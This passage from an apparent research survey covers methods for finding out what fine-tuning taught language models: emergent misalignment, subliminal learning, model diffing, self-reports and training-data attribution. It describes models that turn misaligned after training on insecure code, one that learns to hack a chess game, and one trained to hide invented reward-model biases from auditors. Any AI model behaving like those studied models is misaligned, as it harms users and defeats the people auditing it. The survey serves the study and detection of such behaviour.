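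In the other direction, one question depends on the other mainly for evidence. Boge and Mosig distinguish methods that explain the model itself from methods that explain what in the world makes it successful. They place the information study only in the first group, planing only in the second, and LIME in both. On familiar test cases, LIME's explanations of single decisions may add up to a picture of how the model works. In a domain that scientists do not yet understand, the same explanations may lead them to a pattern in the data. Boge and Mosig also concede that one method can show both what a network learned and how it stores it. In their example, Iten and colleagues plotted a network's activations against known physical quantities. The plots showed which quantities the network had learned and how it encoded them.

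The learning process can also give clues to what a network learned. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training will help to explain predictions, since training produces the function that makes them. Even before looking inside, someone who knew that a network had fixed attention would have good reason to expect it to use the Pizza algorithm. But the starting weights can also affect which algorithm a network learns, so that person would still need to look.

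## Finding out what fine-tuning taught a model

The clock and pizza networks are small enough for researchers to work out a whole procedure and check it. Nobody can do this for a full language model, so it is hard to check a description of what one has learned. Fine-tuning offers a way to test such descriptions. A researcher fine-tunes a model on a chosen dataset, then gives the original and fine-tuned versions to a person or, more often, another language model that has not seen the data. The person or model describes what the training changed, and the researcher grades the description. This tests only descriptions of what a model learned, since no particular response has to be explained.

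Grading requires an answer key, which the dataset may not provide. Two discoveries from 2025 show that a model can learn things from a dataset that nobody would find by reading it.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-meaning it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6%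 on 48 questions they had registered in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, although studying the code alone would have given no reason to expect a different result.

Nadaf looked for an explanation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since only the description changed, it caused any difference in the activations. These differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated domains. Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. On this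 account, fine-tuning made the model act on a representation of recklessness it already had.

The evidence comes from one model. The removal also stopped that model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked all learning of the behaviour rather than just its generalisation. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models also did not reproduce the security-course result. They gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

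In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They ran each original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations to find the centre of the training data. They then measured each of the other prompts' distance from this centre as one minus the cosine similarity, so activations that point the same way have a distance of 0. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be more harmful for prompts nearer the centre. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because they come from the best layer in each case and average over groups of up to 20 prompts.

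The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues found that the same content produced 52.5% less misalignment on average when written as code than when written as advice. They also extracted a direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing it made the second model more misaligned, which is evidence against a single direction for misalignment that works across datasets.

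The two papers are hard to compare on this point because Nadaf took directions from a model that had not been fine-tuned, while Li and colleagues took theirs from fine-tuned models. But both papers needed the original model's activations as well as the data to predict the outcome. So did *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which used a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. So even if emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, one cannot predict it from the dataset alone.

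### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

In the second discovery, the data appear to contain nothing about what the model learned. Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes a conversation, to tell a "teacher" model to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers. They filtered its output and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on what remained. The student developed a preference for owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

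In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. They discarded any output that contained anything but three-digit numbers and separators. For each animal, they trained a student on 10,000 lists and asked it 50 questions, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, 50.4% did in the best run with the model's default system prompt.

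*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the transfer of preferences through numbers to a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The teacher's vector was the average difference that the animal prompt made to the activations, and the student's was the average difference that fine-tuning made. The two pointed in similar directions. When the researchers reset the student's activations along its vector to the original model's values, more than half of the effect disappeared. If an animal's vector could not shift the original model's preferences, the student did not learn to prefer that animal.

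On this explanation, the vector makes the model favour owls and, as an unrelated effect, slightly changes which numbers it produces, in a way specific to that model. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the numbers, and so acquires the preference too. This would explain why the preference rarely passes between different models, since in another model the same numbers would not correspond to the same vector.

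Some pattern in the lists is therefore a data feature, but only a particular model connects it with owls. Similarly, the starting weights determined whether the two-weight network would average its inputs or copy one of them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that people cannot find the relevant patterns by inspecting the data and have to use the model itself.

The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each matrix of original weights W₀ and trains only a small addition to it:

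W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that the preference first grew and then shrank as r increased, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The preference also depended on the wording around the question. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt it had seen in training. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

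Within those limits, a student can learn more than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students trained only on number lists partly acquired a rule to answer in French after a female name, and a tendency to hack in a chess game. In the chess experiment, however, the student trained on the teacher's scores for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, and these scores carry far more information than the numbers themselves. For the French rule, one version used such scores with 90,000 lists, while another used only the numbers but 4.5 million lists.

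### Average differences on unrelated text

Since the data are not enough to show what fine-tuning taught a model, researchers also compare the model before and after fine-tuning. This model comparison, often called model diffing, can work without access to the training examples. Identifying which examples are responsible for a change requires other methods, such as Concept Influence.

The simplest method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they calculated the difference for each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all samples:

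δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) at position j

This gives five vectors, which they interpreted in two ways. First, they inserted a vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. For a student model with a subliminal preference for cats, the predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

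To test whether such clues help, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both models. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model, which was given the true answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as a wrong oven temperature for cakes. Six had emergent misalignment, one had the preference for cats, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, as in the game Taboo. The baseline agent got no clues but could send the models up to 50 prompts.

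| | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Average differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Naming the topic, such as baking, was enough for a grade of 2 on the false facts, as was naming the topic or noticing that the advice was bad for emergent misalignment. The method therefore reliably finds the topic of the fine-tuning, but only sometimes finds what the model learned about it.

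Minder and colleagues also tested whether these differences affect the models' predictions. They ran both versions on the fine-tuning data and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. Its predictions of that data got worse, which suggests that the difference helps the model fit its training set. On ordinary text, two of the three models improved after the same change. The researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, in which the fine-tuning topic influences the model even on text where this makes its predictions worse.

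Averaging can hide changes that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning moves activations one way on half of all texts and the opposite way by the same amount on the other half, the average difference is zero. A rule that applies only after a female name could also have almost no effect on the average over random web text.

### A shared dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can in principle pick up such occasional changes. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with a single dictionary. Each entry has one direction for the original model and another for the fine-tuned one, and the relative lengths of the two directions show where the entry matters. For entry i, the original model's share is

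Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ original‖ / (‖dᵢ original‖ + ‖dᵢ fine-tuned‖)

An entry with a share of 0.5 belongs equally to both models. If the share is near 0, the entry belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model and may be something that model learned during fine-tuning.

In practice, ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Training rewards them for reconstructing activations, and nearly everything in the activations is common to both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss for the difference itself:

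L = ‖Δ − (W fine-tuned − W original) z‖²

Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z records how active each entry is, and the matrices W contain the entries' directions. Only the 80% of entries not reserved for shared content may contribute to this term. To make the differences larger, the researchers had the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

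They tried this on ten fine-tuned models of the same four kinds, taking the three entries most specific to fine-tuning from each. They counted a success if adding or subtracting an entry's direction changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated the entry fitted the training. The new method succeeded on all ten models, and the next best crosscoder on six. The people judging success knew the purpose of the fine-tuning. In a blind comparison, a language model had to infer that purpose from the texts that most activated the entries and two altered responses. Its answers were graded about as high as the best reported for average differences on emergent misalignment and false facts, the same on the guessing game, and lower on the preference for cats.

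Kassem and colleagues also checked that the method doesn't show differences where there are none. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every relevant entry had a share between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test is easy, because two identical models always have identical activations on the same text. Comparing the model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version would have been a harder test.

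The crosscoder provided more structure than an average can. In the models with emergent misalignment, one entry controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the direction for harmful answers to the original model made it misaligned too, which agrees with Nadaf's finding that the capacity was there before fine-tuning. With the preference for cats, the same procedure made the original model express affection for cats, dogs and elephants, so the entry had captured something broader than what the student learned.

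### Comparing scores for the next token

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need no activations at all. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. For a text x and a token v, the method takes the difference

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ fine-tuned(x) − ℓᵛ original(x)

Suppose that, after the words "She moved to", fine-tuning on documents about cakes raises the logit of "London" from 8 to 8.1 and the logit of "cake" from 1 to 3. The model will still output "London", which remains about 160 times as likely as "cake", so nobody reading its response would notice the change. But "cake" stands out when the logits before and after fine-tuning are compared, because its logit rose by 2 and that of "London" by only 0.1.

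A single text could mislead, so the researchers next combine results from many texts. Their recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The 100 tokens that appear in the most lists form the description of what changed.

A second form of aggregation can separate several topics. It arranges the increases in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates M as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The first table gives the weight of each topic at each position, and the second gives the weight of each token in each topic. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code, one topic contained words for baking in English and Chinese, and another contained words for coding. A third consisted almost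 entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the invented training documents. The model had unintentionally been taught the style of the documents along with the facts.

The hardest test used a model from an auditing exercise. Its makers had trained it to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training) and then to conceal them. In that exercise, some teams of auditors failed to uncover the hidden objective even after tens of hours. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. They included "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate", which supposedly raised any recipe's score. In Spanish and multilingual texts, it also found colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

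These tokens would give an auditor a good start, but "chocolate" alone does not show whether the model adds chocolate to recipes or avoids it. The researchers also matched tokens with biases using the full list of 52 biases, so some tokens could easily have matched a bias by chance.

Diff Mining also bears on the objection that learned content is only a summary of behaviour. It works entirely from outputs, so one can find out a good deal about what a model learned without looking inside it. But it uses the scores of tokens the model never writes, on texts unrelated to what the fine-tuning taught, and explaining the model's responses to those texts would not have revealed what it learned.

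### Putting differences into words

The methods so far produce tokens, altered responses or dictionary entries, which someone still has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, produces sentences. It consists of two language models. One receives an activation and writes a description, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match:

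reward = −2(1 − cosine similarity)

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one at right angles to the original activation scores −2. The method uses no human labels, so the descriptions can in principle mention anything that helps with the reconstruction.

The published autoencoders learned to describe ordinary activations, not differences between them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested whether the autoencoders could describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. They combined the activations for three words of an analogy, as in king − man + woman, and checked whether the description named the fourth, "queen". It did 80–87% of the time when they took the activations at the words themselves.

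They then gave the autoencoders the differences between models trained on the guessing game and the originals, with 20 secret words for each of four original models. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks, so the researchers could find out what a model had learned without having it produce a response. As a control, they checked how often each model's descriptions named the other models' words. Most words appeared mainly in the descriptions of the models trained on them, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", turned up for every model, so finding those words is little evidence that a model was trained on them.

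Emergent misalignment was harder. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the grading procedure from the study of average differences and included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The agent that could only chat with the models had five prompts, and the other methods had none.

| Training data | Average differences | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Chat only |
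|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with a remark about genre and format, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the topic only in passing. The agent that read them took the repeated remarks for the main finding.

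Further training helped one autoencoder much more than the other. The researchers rewarded two autoencoders for naming the secret words of six models, then tested them on seven others. The share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. An autoencoder also depends on the fine-tuned model staying close to the original. Its reconstructions were too poor to use for a version of Qwen that had heavy additional training on code.

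### Asking the model

It would take much less work to ask a fine-tuned model what it has learned. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The models answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how they would describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure. The training data showed the behaviour without describing it, and the question included no examples.

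In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that cause emergent misalignment and then on data that reverse it. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did.

But a model trained on risky choices might call itself risk-seeking simply because words about risk have become more likely everywhere, and a misaligned model might call itself harmful because it now gives bad answers to all sorts of questions. Minder and colleagues found that a model trained on risky financial advice was biased towards words such as "stocks" and "investments" even on unrelated text. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also makes these explanations easier to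 believe. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the self-reports, and a single steering vector reproduced the full behavioural effect.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. A general bias towards certain words would not produce the right weights.

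Outside such experiments, models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, for example whether they would give in to a user who disagreed. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (r = 0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did.

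The results are compatible because the fine-tuning experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. An answer that is true of AI systems in general would not change after training on risky lotteries. If the answer does change, that is evidence that something changed in the model, even if we could learn little about the model from the answer alone. Someone who has only the finished model can't make this comparison.

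A report about a tendency also differs from a report about a single answer. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of a property, such as "I am helpful", from counterfactual descriptions, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one". Researchers can check a description of a property by collecting many responses, but to check an explanation of one answer they must intervene on the input or the activations. A model can correctly describe itself as risk-seeking and still be wrong about why it chose a particular lottery, which it may have picked because it came first in the list. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was a false explanation of a single answer, and accurate self-descriptions in the lottery experiments are no reason to trust such explanations more.

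### Does narrow training make the task too easy?

The most serious doubt about all this work is that the models in it are unusual. Each one trained on thousands of examples about a single subject, so it could lower its loss by always favouring that subject. Real fine-tuning usually covers many subjects. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to ordinary chat training, they found few traces or none. In another comparison, they used a model from before its chat training as the baseline, so the difference in activations included the effects of both the chat training and the false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, even though the chat training was much larger.

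They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data for the false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2 for any model. Some of this decline may not be a failure of the method, because the models trained on the mixed data also believed the false facts less firmly. This was especially true of the Llama model, whose traces fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text. In the other two models, belief weakened much less, so the method did miss something they had learned.

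Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. At every ratio, their method, Diff Mining, found more relevant tokens than average differences and led to better grades. This suggests that dilution makes what the model learned harder to detect with average differences but doesn't remove it. However, the diluted models had only one topic to find, and the grader knew what it was.

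Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied the effects of broad training by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from 800,000 samples to reason at length before answering. At each layer, they kept the original model's neurons and trained a small network of sparse features to supply the difference between those neurons' output and that of the reasoning model's neurons. A baseline hybrid with the original neurons and everything else from the reasoning model showed little sign of reasoning. Adding the features restored the long answers and much of the accuracy.

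A language model then sorted the features by the texts that activated them. About 48% concerned general language and 37% concerned mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% concerned distinctive habits of reasoning, such as writing "Wait" and reconsidering. Removing these reasoning features shortened answers by about 4,400 tokens from an average of 7,200 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the general language features shortened answers by half as much but lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, 2.7 points. Saying that this model learned to pause and reconsider would correctly describe the most visible change, but would leave out much of what improved its answers.

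## Tracing responses and learned features to training examples

Comparing a reasoning model with its original showed that training on 800,000 samples had taught it to pause and reconsider, but not which of the samples were responsible. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output or an internal feature. The usual definition is counterfactual: how would this output change if developers had left this example out of training? For a training set D and a measurement m of the trained model, such as its loss on one response, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of an example z as

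influence(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

where θ(D) stands for the parameters that training on D produces.

This definition can give odd results when examples are redundant. In the two-weight case, if we leave out either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), gradient descent from zero still ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the other example constrains the weights in the same way. By this definition, then, neither example has any influence on network A's output for (1, 1). Yet if we left out both, the weights would stay at zero and the output would be 0 instead of 1.

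Direct measurement is also far too slow. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), training a small language model on 2.4 million sentences typically took 23 hours on one graphics processor. Retraining the model with each sentence left out in turn would take that processor about 6,400 years.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, the estimate is

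f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here θ is the trained model's parameters, θ₋ᵢ is the parameters it would have had without example i, N is the number of examples, and f is the quantity to explain. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest. Training on the example moves the parameters the opposite way, so leaving it out shifts them along gᵢ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift larger in directions where the loss rises more slowly. q is the gradient of f, which converts the shift in parameters into a change in f.

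Suppose a model has a single parameter and always outputs it. With half the squared error as the loss, training on the targets 1, 2 and 6 gives their average, 3. For the third example, g = 3 − 6 = −3, while H and q are both 1, so the formula predicts that leaving it out would change the output by −1. The true change is −1.5, since the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is poor because one example is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, it would be off by 0.1%.

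A language model's Hessian is difficult to work with because it has a row and a column for every parameter. The model in the grammar study has 67 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. GradSim leaves out the Hessian, so an example's score depends only on how similar its gradient is to q. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together. K-FAC approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer.

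Even with a better approximation, the formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. This assumption fails even for network A, whose loss is flat along the line of weights that add up to 1, so H has no inverse. Researchers can adjust H to make it invertible, but the formula then estimates something slightly different. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as measures of how strongly the trained model responds to giving a sentence more weight, not as predictions of what retraining without it would do.

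### Sources without the lesson

Even perfect attribution wouldn't show how a network computed its answer or what it learned from the training examples. If a network approves a loan and attribution identifies the 20 past applicants who contributed most to that decision, we still don't know whether the network learned from those applicants to rely on repayment records or on addresses.

Networks A and B learned different rules, but their attributions for the input (1, 1) are identical. In both networks, each training example has zero influence, but leaving out both examples changes the output from 1 to 0.

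Only network B approves the loan for the applicant with (1, −1). Leaving out the entire training set would change neither network's output for this applicant, because the starting weights already gave those answers and the data never changed them. No list of training examples could therefore explain why the two networks disagree here. Attribution also compares only the results of training, so it would not by itself remove what Søgaard calls training-opacity.

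### Sentences that teach a rule without showing it

Dai and colleagues used attribution to find out how language models learn grammar that is rare in their training data. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a rule, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". For each phenomenon, the quantity f was how strongly a model preferred the correct sentences, averaged over several hundred pairs. Because of this averaging, they were attributing something the model had learned in general rather than a single response.

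For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked the training sentences by influence and used hand-written rules to filter out those that directly showed the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from the same starting weights, keeping the rest of the data in the same order. As a control, they removed random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

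Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than removing the random ones did, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models tested. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences were also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original models, while removing another phenomenon's sentences lowered it by 0.3.

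Shared vocabulary explains little of this. The researchers also removed the sentences ranked closest to the test pairs by BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and this did less damage than removing the influential sentences. For the five phenomena where they could test it, removing 60,000 sentences that directly showed the construction also did less damage. For the pair about Raymond's sketch, one of the highly influential sentences was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." It shares almost no words with the pair, but "those products" follows the same rule as "this sketch".

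Dai and colleagues needed a further analysis to find what the influential sentences had in common. Where the comparison was possible, these sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. This suggests that the models generalised from related constructions, but the structural categories came from linguistics, not from the influence scores. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't show which structures mattered.

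Retraining gives much stronger evidence than the scores alone, but only for 60,000 sentences as a group. It does not show that any one sentence mattered, or that the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest falls tended to come from phenomena the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models chose the correct sentence only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so removing data may only have changed how they reacted to the wording of the test.

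Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the training text from which a model had learned a behaviour. They separated out all the training text with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model with this text and another without it, and kept the test cases that only the first model got right. This gave them good reason to think that the first model had learned the behaviour from the separated text. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always have the property itself.

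Earlier work on facts was less encouraging. In a study by Ruis and colleagues, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. TrackStar's developers found that it was worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that state a fact. The grammar study suggests that some of these cases may not be failures. An influential text without the property being traced may have been selected by mistake, or it may have taught the model indirectly, and it is hard to tell which without retraining.

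### Which examples taught a feature

Incidental details in a single response can skew its attribution to training examples. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on misaligned opinions and asked it how to get revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity verification and privacy. They used a sparse autoencoder to group the training data by topic, and ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, which had little to do with the violence.

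Concept Influence replaces the response with an internal feature. Researchers choose a direction v in the activations, such as the direction of a probe for "evil" or of a sparse autoencoder feature. The quantity to explain is then

fᵥ(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the model's activation on a test input x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, so an example scores highly if training on it would strongly change the activation along v. For the revenge question, this picked out groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

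Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, each half harmless and half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, and retrained the model. Another language model then rated how evil its answers were. Removing the top examples reduced the rating substantially on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model's answers far more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, for example, the rating rose from about 1% to roughly 10%.

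A cheaper version skips the gradients. If we ignore the Hessian and the way changes in parameters connect the test input with the training example, all that remains is how much the example pushes the activation along v. One can approximate this push by comparing the activation on the training answer with the activation on the answer the model would have given anyway:

v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

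Kowal and colleagues call this Projection Difference. Dropping the second term as well gives the Vector Filter, which measures only how strongly the feature is active on the training answer. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142, and the Vector Filter took 57.

On ordinary data, the Vector Filter did best, though it needs the least compute of the methods. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8.

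But the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on maths problems with mistakes in them, perhaps because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil even if training on it has bad effects. The filter measures what an example resembles before fine-tuning rather than what training on it would do. Cases like this, where the harm is least visible in the data, would need the slower method.

Concept Influence connects training data with a feature, but it doesn't necessarily show where the feature came from. The direction v is fixed in advance, and the method estimates which examples would change the model's activation along it. If Nadaf is right that fine-tuning makes a model act on a representation of recklessness it already had, the examples that created that representation are in the pre-training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) addresses such origins more directly by tracing neurons,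 attention heads and sparse autoencoder features to the training samples that most affect how they function.

A related experiment filters data by the geometry of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Minegishi and colleagues' proposed explanation of emergent misalignment. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Training that strengthens one feature may therefore also strengthen a harmful feature with a similar direction.

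To test this, Minegishi and colleagues took a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half whose features were closest to toxic ones. After training on the rest, Gemma-2 2B gave 57 misaligned answers instead of 87. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, so the improvement did not come only from having less data. But asking a language model to choose the examples worked about as well. If the removed half was mostly insecure code, both methods may have found the examples a careful reader would have removed. The result fits the overlap explanation, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained.

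### Similar text and influential text

Steerling-8B is a language model designed to make its outputs traceable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it to route its predictions through a layer of concepts, so that its score for each output token is an exact sum of contributions (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Users can trace an output to input tokens, concepts and training data. The procedure for tracing it to training data is to "retrieve similar training data".

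Similar text can show what the model may have drawn on, but not how the model would have behaved without that text in training. If a fact appears in a thousand near-identical documents, a search will find them all, even though leaving out any one of them would probably change nothing. A search could also miss the sentence about "those products" in the grammar study. A concept's contribution to one of Steerling's outputs is part of the computation, but linking that concept to a similar document is an educated guess about where the model learned it.

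*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to evaluate attribution that reflect this difference. One tests whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. The other tests whether the scores rank known supporting examples first, which a good search engine can do without information about the model.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues compared both kinds of method on small models in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). Their own method, DABGO, makes one copy of the model slightly more likely to produce a given text and another slightly less likely. It then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. To evaluate a ranking, they trained the original model for one more step on the top examples and measured how much the probability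 of the text changed, in either direction.

| Change in probability | Wikipedia, top example | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literature, top example | Literature, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 2% | 9% | 43% | 43% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 159% | 68% | 76% | 104% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 44% | 15% | 128% | 259% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 4% | 10% | 62% | 61% |
| DABGO | 134% | 77% | 98% | 471% |

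Shared words predicted influence well on Wikipedia, presumably because a statement about a person or place tends to use the same names as its source. They predicted it much less well in literature, where the model was imitating a style. However, this measure of influence shows the effect of seeing an example again, which is not the same as the effect of never having seen it. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained models without the top examples. Removing the examples DABGO selected again had the largest effect, but this check covered only four generated texts.

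That kind of check matters because a plausible influence score can poorly predict the effect of changing the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weights.

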